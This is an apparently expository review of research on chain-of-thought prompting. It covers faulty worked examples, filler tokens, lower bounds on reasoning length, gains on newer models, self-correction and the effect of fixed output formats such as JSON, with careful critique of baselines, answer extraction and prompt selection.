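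Critics objected that earlier findings like this one came from a few fairly easy tasks. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, therefore repeated the experiment with Codex on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks chosen because earlier models had scored below the average human rater on them. Examples with sound reasoning steps gave the best average accuracy, followed closely by examples with faulty steps, and then by examples with answers only. Codex answered almost every question under all three prompts, so missing answers cannot explain the difference. While preparing the faulty examples, the team found that the existing "correct" examples for at least three of the tasks already contained errors, including the claim that −61 times −3 is 123.

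Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that valid reasoning in the prompt is not the main source of the gain, and they question whether the gain reflects logical reasoning at all. Their results fit the first conclusion, although some of their faulty examples still contained useful information. Their example for true-or-false expressions gave the correct order for evaluating brackets, "not", "and" and "or", and only the steps after it were wrong.

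Wang and colleagues read the model's answers and found that in almost all cases where it got the right answer after seeing faulty examples, its own steps were valid. The examples led the model to work through the problem before answering, and it did the working correctly, as a pupil who already knows how to subtract can after seeing a badly worked example. The results therefore don't support the doubt about reasoning.

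In the same study, Wang and colleagues gave some example questions irrelevant solutions. A question about Leah's chocolates, for instance, came with a solution about the length of Patricia's hair, with different numbers. Accuracy fell to 11.0%, below the score with no steps. In 15 of 20 outputs they read, the model's own steps were irrelevant to the question. Putting the parts of the examples in random order reduced accuracy to 23.1%. These prompts still had the form of step-by-step reasoning, so the form alone does not produce the gain. Together with the failure of late explanations, this is good evidence that the steps contribute to the answer, although it doesn't show that every step matters or that a right answer always depends on sound steps.

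Wang and colleagues suggest that the models acquired much of this ability in pretraining and that the examples mainly specify an output format. By "format" they mean writing relevant steps in order before the answer. This affects how the model reaches an answer, whereas format compliance in the grader's sense affects only whether a program can read it. On their account, then, worked examples mostly elicit latent capability. Their results for Flan-PaLM, a model trained on step-by-step solutions to both kinds of question, fit this account, since none of the damaged examples changed its accuracy significantly.

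All these experiments used models from 2022 or earlier. A current reasoning model writes out steps without an example to copy, so faulty examples would instead test whether bad reasoning in the prompt can disrupt the steps it would otherwise write.

### Dots in place of steps

The finding that dots did nothing for LaMDA does not hold for all models. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau and colleagues, 2024), small models trained on artificial number puzzles learned to use a row of dots before the answer to solve puzzles they could not solve when answering immediately. Meaningless tokens can therefore add useful computation, at least after suitable training.

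That training was hard to get right. Pfau and colleagues trained some models on a mixture of dots and worked solutions whose steps depended on the puzzle. These models' accuracy with dots stayed at the baseline for puzzles of lengths 12 and 14. One model exceeded 95% at length 10, but it still scored 93.0% with a tenth of the dots, so it made little use of them.

A likely reason is that dots and written steps add different kinds of computation. The network can process all the dots in parallel, which helps if a problem splits into independent parts. A written step feeds the result of one pass through the network into the next, which is more useful when each part of a problem depends on the one before. In the invented pencil problem, for example, the number left over depends on the number handed out.

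*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) repeated the test on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open-weight models. Each prompt contained five examples with filler, followed by a question, more filler and the word "Answer:". On a task that involved adding two facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens (numbers in sequence) raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a two-step task about the positions of letters, either kind of filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70%.

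Filler placed before the question did not help. The model processes each token using only the text up to that point, so it cannot use filler to work on a question that comes later. This control makes it unlikely that a longer prompt alone raised the score.

Extra computation without written reasoning can therefore raise scores on larger and more recent models, contrary to what the 2022 test suggested. The increases are 3 to 9 points, compared with the 30 or more that written steps added for the best models in 2022. Because the tasks and models differ, we can't infer from these ranges what share of a chain-of-thought gain comes from computation that the words do not express. Measuring that share would require testing the same model on the same questions, once with written steps and once with filler of equal length.

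### Problems larger than the examples

Worked examples might teach a model a general procedure, or only a pattern that fits problems very like the ones shown. One way to tell which is to test the model on longer problems. Wei and colleagues did this with a task that asks for the last letter of each word in a name. Their examples used two-word names. When the examples included reasoning steps, PaLM answered correctly for nearly all new two-word names, 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names. When the examples gave only answers, it failed on the longer names.

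Longer problems give more chances for error, so accuracy should fall somewhat even if the model follows the right procedure. But a model that gets 99% of two-word names right, and errs at the same rate on every word, should get about 98% of four-word names right. The actual fall is much steeper. PaLM carried something over from the examples to longer names, but less reliably than if it had followed a general rule.

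In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly and colleagues (2024) ran a more demanding version with Blocksworld, a traditional planning test in which a solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. If blocks A, B and C are on a table and the goal is a tower with A at the bottom and C at the top, the plan is to pick up B, put it on A, pick up C and put it on B. Working upwards from the bottom builds a tower of any height, so someone who has understood this rule from a three-block example can build a tower with 20 blocks.

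Stechly and colleagues varied how closely the examples in their prompts matched the test problems and how tall the towers in those problems were. Worked examples helped substantially only when they were highly specific to the type of problem, and the gains faded quickly as towers grew taller than those in the examples. The researchers take this as a sign that the models did not learn a general procedure from the examples. If so, a high score on towers no taller than those in the examples would overstate the models' planning ability.

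Slips are again a competing explanation. A tower of three blocks takes four actions and a tower of 20 takes 38. If a model follows the right rule and gets each action right 98% of the time, it will complete about 92% of the small towers but only 46% of the tall ones. To distinguish slips from a missing procedure, an evaluator has to look at individual actions. If slips are the cause, the error rate per action should stay about the same as towers grow, whereas a model copying a pattern should make more errors per action on towers taller than those it has seen.

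The later paper *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports that major models given worked examples tended to match the examples' style but often failed to reach correct solutions. In Blocksworld, models had difficulty accurately tracking the blocks' positions as they carried out a plan. A model that loses track of the blocks may fail even if it knows the rule, so its low score doesn't show whether the examples taught it a procedure.

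### Tasks that need written steps

There is a theoretical reason to expect that a language model can't reliably solve some problems without writing something first. Suppose a model is asked whether a driver can get from A to D using these one-way roads, listed in no particular order: C to D, E to F, A to B, B to C. A model that writes out its steps can easily find that A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads to D, so the answer is yes. Each step takes one look at the list and records how far the search has got. If the last road on the list went from B to E instead, the answer would be no. A model that has to answer immediately must combine all the roads at once, even though whether each road matters depends on the others.

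Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, use a simplified description of a language model to prove a lower bound on the number of tokens it must write to solve this problem. Wherever the input is cut in two, the model can use everything after the cut when it produces a token. From before the cut, it can use only a summary of a bits, made without knowing what comes after, and at most b tokens that it looks up. Each token the model writes is added to the text and is available from then on. If a and b stay fixed as the map grows, any method that always gives the right answer must write a number of tokens at least proportional to the number of roads.

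The proof constructs two maps that the model cannot distinguish. A summary of a bits has only 2^a possible values, so if there are more than 2^a possible beginnings of the list, two must share a summary. With a = 3, nine beginnings are enough. Tomlinson and colleagues choose the beginnings so that, for any two, some shared ending makes the answer yes for one map and no for the other. They also add the same decoy roads to both maps to use up the b lookups. The model then has the same information about both maps and writes the same next token for each. With enough decoys, this happens at every step, so the model's final answer is the same for both maps and wrong for one. A longer chain of thought requires more decoys, and the size of the map limits how many can fit.

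In this simplified description, a fixed row of dots would not help, because the dots would be the same for both maps. The written tokens have to contain partial results. The gains from filler on DeepSeek and Kimi are compatible with this, because those questions were short and the bound is about problems that keep growing in size.

The bound describes how the number of tokens grows, so it sets no minimum for a map with four roads, which a large model may well solve without any steps. It also applies only to certain problems. For example, if each entry in a list points to the next entry to look up, the number of tokens needed grows with the length of the chain, not the length of the whole list.

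Tomlinson and colleagues also tested reasoning models on the road problem and two others with similar bounds. GPT-5.2's use of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to problem size, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens. Performance dropped substantially when the reasoning budget was too small. On problems like these, a gain from asking for steps comes from added computation. Rescoring the immediate responses with a more lenient extractor would not reproduce the gain, because those responses would not contain the correct answers.

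## The same prompts on newer models

In 2022, asking models to write out their steps added 30 points or more on school mathematics, because they mostly answered immediately otherwise. Developers have since trained models on large amounts of worked reasoning, and many models now write out steps without being asked. A stronger prompt therefore has less to add, and the size of any gain depends heavily on the baseline the evaluator chooses.

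### Where steps helped in 2024

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) reviewed the first two years of research on step-by-step prompting. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that together made 1,218 comparisons between asking for steps and asking for an immediate answer. Asking for steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as following coin flips, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.1% without steps and 56.8% with them.

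Sprague and colleagues' own tests, on 20 datasets and 14 models, gave similar results. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but were close to zero for common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. Format is unlikely to explain these results, because the researchers adapted the extractor to each model and dataset until few outputs were unreadable.

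They also separated planning from calculation. For GSM8K, the model first wrote its plan as a short program. It then answered directly from the plan, worked through the plan step by step, or had a Python interpreter run the program. On many datasets, having a plan accounted for less than half of the gain, and most of it came from working through the plan. Using the interpreter usually did better still. So on these problems the models could often plan the calculation but made mistakes when they had to do it without writing out the steps.

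All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the comparison was always with an order to answer immediately.

### An order to answer at once

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), the Wharton group that later tested expert roles, made this comparison on newer models in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. They gave eight models the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, asking each question 25 times under each of three conditions. The direct prompt ended with "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." The second ended with "Think step by step." The default prompt had neither instruction.

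Asking for steps raised average accuracy over the direct prompt by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest gains among the five models without built-in reasoning. GPT-4o-mini gained 4.4%, which was not statistically significant. The three models that reason before answering even when not asked to changed little: o3-mini gained 2.9%, o4-mini gained 3.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%.

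Meincke and colleagues also counted how many questions each model got right in all 25 trials, in at least 90% of them, and in at least 51%. By the strictest count, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still improved, by 10.1%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2% even though its average had risen. This can happen if, for example, a model goes from 5 correct answers to 20 on a hard question and from 25 to 24 on an easy one, which raises its average but leaves it with one fewer perfect question. The strictest count is very sensitive to slips, since a model that is right 98% of the time on a question has only a 60% chance of getting it right 25 times in a row. The count is useful to someone who needs the same answer every time, but a drop in it is poor evidence of lost ability.

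In the default condition, where models were given only the question, most models without built-in reasoning wrote a short chain of thought anyway. The direct prompt was therefore not a neutral baseline, because it told models to stop doing something that helped them. Suppose a model scores 60% when told to answer directly, 72% when given only the question and 74% when asked for steps (invented figures). An evaluator who compares the first and last scores would report a gain of 14 points, but 12 of those points come from removing the direct prompt and only 2 from asking for steps.

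Even the Wharton default is an imperfect baseline, because it also omits the instruction to write "The correct answer is" before the answer. Comparing it with the step-by-step prompt therefore mixes the effect of asking for steps with the effect of specifying a format. A fourth condition, with the format instruction but neither of the other sentences, would separate the two effects.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the bare question as the baseline on GSM8K. It tested three models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The last column gives the best result with worked examples from the dataset.

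| Model | Question only (%) | "Let's think step by step" (%) | Worked examples, best result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral, trained for mathematics | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

Asking for steps raised Llama's score by 14 points. Llama sometimes answered before reasoning. In a problem about mixing drinks, it began with "16 liters", reached the correct answer of 15, and then returned to 16. Mathstral and Qwen already reasoned before answering, and gained only about 2 points.

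Worked examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues think that imitating the examples' style and format distracts a model that already has its own way of solving such problems. They describe a similar loss for Qwen, reporting that it scored at most 83.4% with examples, but their results include a score of 87.6% with examples when a second prompt asked for the final answer. With that score, Qwen's loss is about 1 point. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues likewise found that the Qwen2.5 models did no better with worked examples than with a simple request for steps.

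Adding examples can also raise a score only by improving format compliance. With a strict extractor, Qwen's score rose from 3.0% with one example to 81.1% with sixteen. When Pushkin and colleagues used the second prompt to extract answers from the same solutions, Qwen scored 86.9% with one example and 84.5% with sixteen. The extra examples led Qwen to put its answer in the expected place, but slightly reduced the number of correct answers.

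### Four versions of a mathematics prompt

Rouzegar and Makrehchi (2025), in *The Impact of Role Design in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, revised a prompt for multiple-choice MATH questions three times. The "roles" in their title are the system, user and assistant parts of a chat, not personas. The basic prompt asked for a single letter. The second told the model to solve a mathematics question, the third asked for an explanation after the letter, and the fourth asked for reasoning before the letter.

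Rouzegar and Makrehchi tried each version in five layouts, two with no examples and three with three solved examples each. The table shows GPT-4o's average results for each group. The score is F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. Guessing among five options would give about 0.20. Compliance is the share of outputs in the requested form, which they did not measure for the last prompt.

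| Prompt | Score, no examples | Compliance, no examples | Score, examples | Compliance, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.34 | 100% | 0.38 | 100% |
| Solve the mathematics question | 0.41 | 69% | 0.37 | 96% |
| Letter, then explanation | 0.49 | 30% | 0.34 | 100% |
| Reasoning, then letter | 0.46 | | 0.50 | |

Without examples, the score rose over the first three prompts while compliance fell sharply, the opposite of what a format gain would look like. Longer replies could still be scored because a separate processing step extracted the letter. Rouzegar and Makrehchi read the replies and found that the better ones often included reasoning. The demand for a single letter had apparently led GPT-4o to answer without reasoning first, and it did better when it did not comply.

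With examples to copy, GPT-4o kept to the format, and its score stayed low until the last prompt let it reason before answering. This agrees with the 2022 control, in which explanations placed after the answer added almost nothing. GPT-3.5 fits the pattern less well. Without examples, it almost never complied with the basic prompt, yet it scored only 0.24 and 0.38 in the two layouts.

Rouzegar and Makrehchi don't report how many questions they used, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences are larger than chance would produce. Their processing step also made mistakes. In one example from another dataset, GPT-4o answered C and the program recorded A.

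### A prompt with rules, on three models

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared three prompts on GSM8K. The first was the question alone, and the second asked for steps. The third, called "Sculpting", also asked for steps, but it told the model that it was "a pure mathematical reasoning engine", forbade outside common sense and required the words "Final Answer:" before the result.

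| Model and number of questions | Question only (%) | Steps (%) | Steps with rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 100 | 86 | 91 | 93 |
| GPT-4o, 100 | 88 | 93 | 97 |
| GPT-5, 100 | 97 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5, 1,317 | 94.00 | 96.36 | 94.00 |

Khan calls this a "Prompting Inversion" and argues that the rules stop a mid-level model from making unwarranted assumptions but make a stronger model read questions too literally. In the iPhone problem, one of Khan's examples, Suzy's phone is 1 year old, Ben's is "two times older" and Brandon's is four times older than Ben's. The expected answer for Brandon's phone is 8 years. With the rules, GPT-5 took "two times older" to mean 1 + 2 = 3 years and got the question wrong.

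The evidence for the first half of the inversion is weak. The rules beat plain steps on GPT-4o by only four questions out of 100. If two equally good prompts disagree on four questions, the same prompt will be right on all four one time in eight. Some of Khan's illustrations of the advantage are also doubtful. In one, the prompt without rules also reaches the correct answer. Another lists the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and defines each term as the previous term plus its own position. By that definition the sixth term is 18, but the listed numbers increase by 1, 2, 3 and 4, which makes it 17. Khan counts 18 as a success for the rules and 17 as an error.

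Part of the lead on GPT-4o could also be format gain from the way answers were extracted. The extractor looked first for "Final Answer:", which only the prompt with rules requested. If it found neither that nor a boxed answer, it took the last number in the text. Khan had already found this fallback unreliable, because it reads "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" as 40.

The result on GPT-5 is stronger. On the full set, GPT-5 made 79 errors with the rules in the prompt and 48 without them. If the two prompts were equally good, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time, even assuming they never failed on the same question. Any shared failures would make it even less likely. The extractor can't easily explain the gap either, since it favoured the prompt with rules. But GPT-5 also made 79 errors when given only the question, so the rules cancelled the benefit of asking for steps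 but didn't push GPT-5 below its ordinary level. It is also unclear which model this was, because the version name Khan gives is dated October 2024, well before OpenAI released GPT-5.

Asking for steps removed a similar share of errors on all three models: 5 of 14 for GPT-4o-mini (about 36%), 5 of 12 for GPT-4o (about 42%) and 31 of 79 for GPT-5 (about 39%), although the first two figures depend on five questions each. The gain in points fell from 5 on GPT-4o to 2.4 on the full GPT-5 test, but GPT-5 had only 6 points left to gain over the bare question, which makes a trend in the scores hard to see. Near the ceiling, ambiguous questions like the one about the phones also make up more of the remaining errors, so a prompt may gain or lose points by changing how the model reads the wording.

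### Choosing a prompt on the test questions

Rouzegar and Makrehchi wrote each new MATH prompt after seeing how the previous one had scored, and they mention no separate questions for trying prompts out. Luck therefore probably inflated the best score. The amount depends on how often the prompts differ in whether the model answers a question correctly, since an easy set of questions helps them all. Suppose an evaluator tries twenty equally good prompts, the number in the MATH experiment, on 100 questions, and any two prompts differ in this way on 20 of them. The best score will then be about 6 points too high on average. With 1,000 questions and the same rate of disagreement, it will be about 2 points too high.

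If the evaluator then compares the winner with the plain prompt on 100 held-out questions, the winner's expected lead is zero, because luck on the first set doesn't carry over. A single comparison can still be off by 4 or 5 points, but it is as likely to favour the plain prompt as the winner.

The held-out set no longer offers this protection if the evaluator sees the score, revises the prompt and tests it on the same questions. Reading individual errors has the same effect, because a rule written to fix a particular question will tend to fix it. Khan based the rules on errors in preliminary experiments, but the large GPT-5 run allows a rough check. Removing the 100 sampled questions leaves 1,217. If those 100 had the same results in both runs, plain steps scored about 96.1% on the remaining questions and steps with rules about 93.8%, so the gap does not come from the sample in which Khan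 first noticed it.

Selection can't explain the whole gain on MATH either, because the reasoning-first prompt beat the basic one in all five layouts for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. But selection does affect how large the gain appears. GPT-4o scored 0.20 higher with the best of the twenty combinations (0.53) than with the basic prompt in its simplest layout (0.33). Averaged over the five layouts, it scored 0.12 higher with the reasoning-first prompt than with the basic one.

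### Tests on models from 2026

Recent models still do much worse on some questions when told to answer immediately. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces 967 questions that each combine four steps, at least one of them mathematical. One asks which party in the home country of *Candida*'s author was founded *n* years before 1968, where *n* is the number of three-person committees that can be formed from seven people. The author is Bernard Shaw, the country is Ireland, *n* is 35 and the answer is Fine Gael.

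| Model | Four options, direct (%) | Four options, steps (%) | Exact wording, direct (%) | Exact wording, steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 70.8 | 22.9 | 27.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4 | 73.1 | 20.7 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9 | 72.6 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.0 | 72.1 | 17.8 | 36.0 |

With four answer options, writing out steps added 18 to 28 points. Gu and colleagues also asked each of the four parts as a separate question. Steps raised accuracy on the combined question by 21.9 points on average when models could answer all four parts, but added nothing when they got three of the four wrong. This suggests that the models had the facts but often could not combine them without writing out steps. The result also fits the division that Sprague and colleagues found in 2024. Sprague and colleagues saw no overall gain on MuSiQue, a set of questions that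 link several facts, while Gu and colleagues built their questions from parts of MuSiQue and added calculations.

On questions where models had to write the answer themselves, Claude's score fell. Answers had to match the key exactly, so "the Fine Gael party" would count as wrong if the key were "Fine Gael". Claude chose the right option more often with steps, so it probably hadn't become worse at finding the answer. It more likely added extra words to correct answers, which would also explain why its score for partial word overlap fell from 37.2 to 32.3.

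*Omanic* compares two instructions, one of which forbids steps, and has no condition in which the models receive only the question. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) has the same problem. It reports that some models scored 0% when told to answer with just "positive" or "negative" and 79% to 96% when asked for steps. The paper tried three wordings of the direct prompt and concluded that format was not the cause. But 0% is far below chance. As with the low yes-or-no scores from 2022, the scoring program may have found no usable answers, which could be checked by reading the raw outputs but not by rewording the prompt.

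None of these 2026 tests gives a current model the bare question and then adds a role, a request for steps and a fixed answer format one at a time. They show that some recent models do much worse when they are not allowed to write out their reasoning, but not how much a request for steps adds when the models are free to reason anyway.

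## Asking for a check of the answer, and demanding a fixed format

Prompts that ask for reasoning often contain one of two further instructions. The first tells the model to check its answer, which should raise the score if the model can find its own mistakes. The second requires a fixed format such as JSON, which puts each part of an answer in a named field so other programs can use it. Many developers suspect that a fixed format lowers the score. Both instructions can also change how many answers the extractor can read.

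### A second look without outside help

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can correct their answers without being told if the first one was right. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and then answered again, for up to two rounds. After two rounds, every model was less accurate on every test than with its first answers. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

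Huang and colleagues found that several gains from self-correction reported in earlier studies came from the way the tests were set up. Some studies used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising, so the model never changed a right answer to a wrong one. With that rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. But each question has five options, so a model that replaced every wrong answer with a random untried option would reach about 88% in two rounds.

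In another study, the first prompt told the model to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the later request to review the text made clear that it had to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues repeated this with GPT-3.5, the review raised the share of concepts used from 53.0% to 61.1%. Stating the requirement in the first prompt gave 81.8% without any review, and adding the review lowered that to 75.1%.

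Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can't reliably judge whether their own reasoning is right. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look relevant, so asking a model to find problems with its answer may push it towards a wrong option. However, their breakdown of changed answers doesn't separate out those the program could not read, so some of the losses may be due to format.

### What a revision gains and loses

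Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, express the effect of revision as a formula. The net change in accuracy equals the wrong answers that the model catches and repairs, minus the right answers that it flags and damages:

change = (1 − a) × c × r − a × f × d

Here *a* is the share of first answers that are right. The model flags a share *c* of the wrong answers for revision and corrects a share *r* of those. It also flags a share *f* of the right answers and makes a share *d* of those wrong.

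Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right at first (all figures are invented). It then flags 20 of the 30 wrong answers and corrects half of them, which gains 10 points. It also flags 14 of the 70 right answers and makes half of them wrong, which loses 7. The score rises from 70 to 73. If the model instead revised all 100 answers at the same rates, it would gain 15 points and lose 35, and the score would fall to 50.

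Revision is riskier for a more accurate model, which has more right answers to damage and fewer wrong ones to repair. With 90 right answers and the original rates, selective revision would gain about 3 right answers and lose 9. If repair and damage are equally likely, a model that starts at 70% accuracy must flag wrong answers at 2.3 times the rate of right ones to break even, and a model that starts at 90% must flag them at 9 times the rate.

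The formula depends on the scoring program to identify the right answers. Suppose 10 of the 30 answers marked wrong were right, but the extractor could not find them. If the review leads the model to restate them clearly, the formula counts ten repairs even though the model has not changed any of those answers.

### Separating changed answers from recovered ones

Chen and colleagues therefore split the change in score according to whether the extractor could read the first and final answers. The content part is the number of answers that went from wrong to right minus the number that went from right to wrong, counting only questions where the extractor could read both answers. The format part is the number of right final answers that replaced unreadable ones minus the number of right first answers that became unreadable. Questions with two unreadable answers count as wrong both times, so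 the two parts add up to the total change.

They applied this to Gemma-4-12B and four Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, in 29 combinations of model, test and prompt wording. Each model reasoned step by step, answered, and then reviewed its work for up to two rounds. They also tested two much larger models, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B and Tencent's Hy3. The table shows the results on MMLU, with the last three columns in percentage points.

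| Model | First answers unreadable (%) | Change in score | Content part | Format part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 14.3 | +2.0 | −2.3 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.7 | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 18.8 | +10.5 | 0.0 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.8 | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | | +4.0 | 0.0 | +4.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B | 32 | +17.5 | 0.0 | +17.5 |
| Hy3 | 49 | +27.5 | 0.0 | +27.5 |

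All seven models scored higher after reviewing their answers. But where both answers were readable, the two smallest models did slightly worse after the review, and the others hardly changed. Results on other tests were similar. The 0.8B and 2B models changed between 4.5% and 19.9% of their readable answers, and the content part of the score change was negative in five of six combinations, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that reviewing does harm.

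For the models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, the content part was within one point of zero on most tests. The clearest exception was TriviaQA, a test of short factual answers, where reviewing added 3.0 points of content for the 4B model. Because the study tested only one model of each size, it can't show whether size itself causes the difference.

Format can also make a review look harmful. Chen and colleagues' first prompts included a placeholder for the final answer, which the model sometimes copied literally, and encouraged a long re-derivation that often ran out of tokens. With those prompts, the review lowered the 2B model's GSM8K score by 21.3 points. With clearer prompts and more tokens, it lowered the score by 1.7 points. The same changes turned the 4B model's loss of 6.8 points into a gain of 1.0.

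Chen and colleagues claim that the format part tracks the total change more closely than the content part in all eight such comparisons, but their own figures contradict this in one case. For the 0.8B model on ARC, a test of school science, the total fell from +0.7 to −4.0 points. The format part rose, so the content part must have fallen from about +4.4 to −4.7. The earlier extractor often misread multiple-choice answers, so the +4.4 may be an error.

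### Answers the model had not finished

Many first answers were unreadable because the model ran out of tokens. A second pass can fix the format of these answers, but it also gives the model extra computation to finish reasoning. The label "format part" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that the model already had the answer and only failed to state it properly.

To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the text that the Qwen models had written before and after review. They then made the model add a final letter or number to each text, with software that blocked every other kind of token. Every answer was now readable, and the 9B model's gain on MMLU fell from 14.5 to 5.3 points. The 4B model's gain fell from 10.5 to 4.8. On the combinations where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, this control removed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content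 part. (Chen and colleagues count eight such combinations, but their figures fit only six.)

So most of the apparent improvement came from fixing the format of answers. Chen and colleagues do not establish what caused the remaining 5-point gain on MMLU. One plausible cause is that the second pass completed some unfinished reasoning, which would raise the score because a guess forced from a partial solution is wrong more often than an answer based on a complete one.

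A second check supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues added "Therefore, my final answer is" to the end of the unreadable first responses and let the models generate up to 32 more tokens. On MMLU, where blind guessing would give 25%, this produced the right answer for 66% of the 9B model's unreadable responses, close to the 70% from the full review. For the 4B model, the figures were 41% and 56%. The smaller model seems to have gained more from the review than a chance to state its answer.

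Chen and colleagues did not run these controls on the two largest models. Hy3's content part is zero, but it was measured only on the 51% of MMLU questions where both answers were readable. These were probably the easier ones, because hard questions tend to need longer reasoning, which is more likely to hit the limit. A good deal of Hy3's 27.5-point gain may therefore come from reasoning that the model finished only on the second pass.

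A model could do better by revising only the answers it is unsure of. The "calibration floor" of the title is the minimum quality its confidence signal needs to gain at least one point this way. Chen and colleagues measure quality as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On ARC, the 0.8B model's best signal reached 0.65, below the floor of 0.84. For models with 4 billion parameters or more, confidence was sometimes a better guide, but the models changed so few readable answers that even a perfect choice of which revisions to keep would probably have added less than 4 points.

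### Fixed formats and lost accuracy

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with JSON and similar formats. It found much lower scores on reasoning tasks with the required formats, and concluded that format restrictions impair reasoning. The table shows results for four of the paper's models on GSM8K, where the JSON prompt specified one field for reasoning and one for the answer.

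| Model | Free text (% correct) | JSON (% correct) | JSON outputs unreadable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 23.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 0.0 |

Tam and colleagues argue that unreadable output is not the main cause of the losses. This is true of GPT-3.5, which lost 27 points although nearly all of its outputs were readable, but probably not of Claude 3 Haiku. If Claude's unreadable outputs had been right as often as its free-text answers, they would account for about 52 of the 63 points it lost. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, Claude scored 87.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 74.7%, so writing JSON did not by itself make these models much worse at arithmetic.

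Putting the answer field before the reasoning field can also remove the benefit of reasoning. Tam and colleagues tested "JSON mode", a setting intended to guarantee valid JSON, on the last-letters task. In this mode, GPT-3.5 put the answer before the reasoning in every response and scored 1.8%, compared with 56.7% in free text. The 2022 prompts that placed the explanation after the answer had the same effect.

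Requiring a fixed format sometimes helped when the task was to choose from a list. On a medical test with 49 possible diagnoses, JSON mode raised Gemini's accuracy from 41.6% to 84.9%. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers prevented errors in selecting one.

Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* (November 2024) on behalf of .txt, which builds software that enforces output formats. One of Tam and colleagues' JSON-mode prompts for Llama 3 8B included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't name a tool or mention JSON. Kurt wrote a prompt that described the fields, put reasoning first and included a worked example. With the format enforced, the model scored 78% on GSM8K, 77% on last letters and 44% on tracking swapped objects. Without enforcement, it scored 77%, 73% and 41%.

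Kurt concludes that enforcing a format improves performance, but the evidence is weak. The last-letters test has 150 questions, so a 4-point lead is six questions. The reply does show that much of the loss reported for Llama 3 came from the prompts, since the model could solve these problems in JSON once the prompt explained what to write.

### Which models lose accuracy, and where

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested four newer models on five benchmarks with a much more demanding JSON prompt. The JSON prompt required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, predict likely mistakes, verify each step and suggest another way to check the answer. The plain prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning and an answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the JSON prompt replaced the plain one.

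| Model | GSM8K | MATH, hardest level | Logical deduction | Tracking swapped objects | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −2.0 | +5.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | −34.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +2.3 |
| GPT-4o | +2.0 | −16.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 | −10.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −4.0 | −26.0 | −8.0 | −24.0 | −19.3 |

These are single runs, mostly on 100 questions each, so the small differences mean little. Over three runs on the hardest MATH problems, Sonnet's gain disappeared, while Haiku lost 36 points and GPT-4o-mini lost 28.

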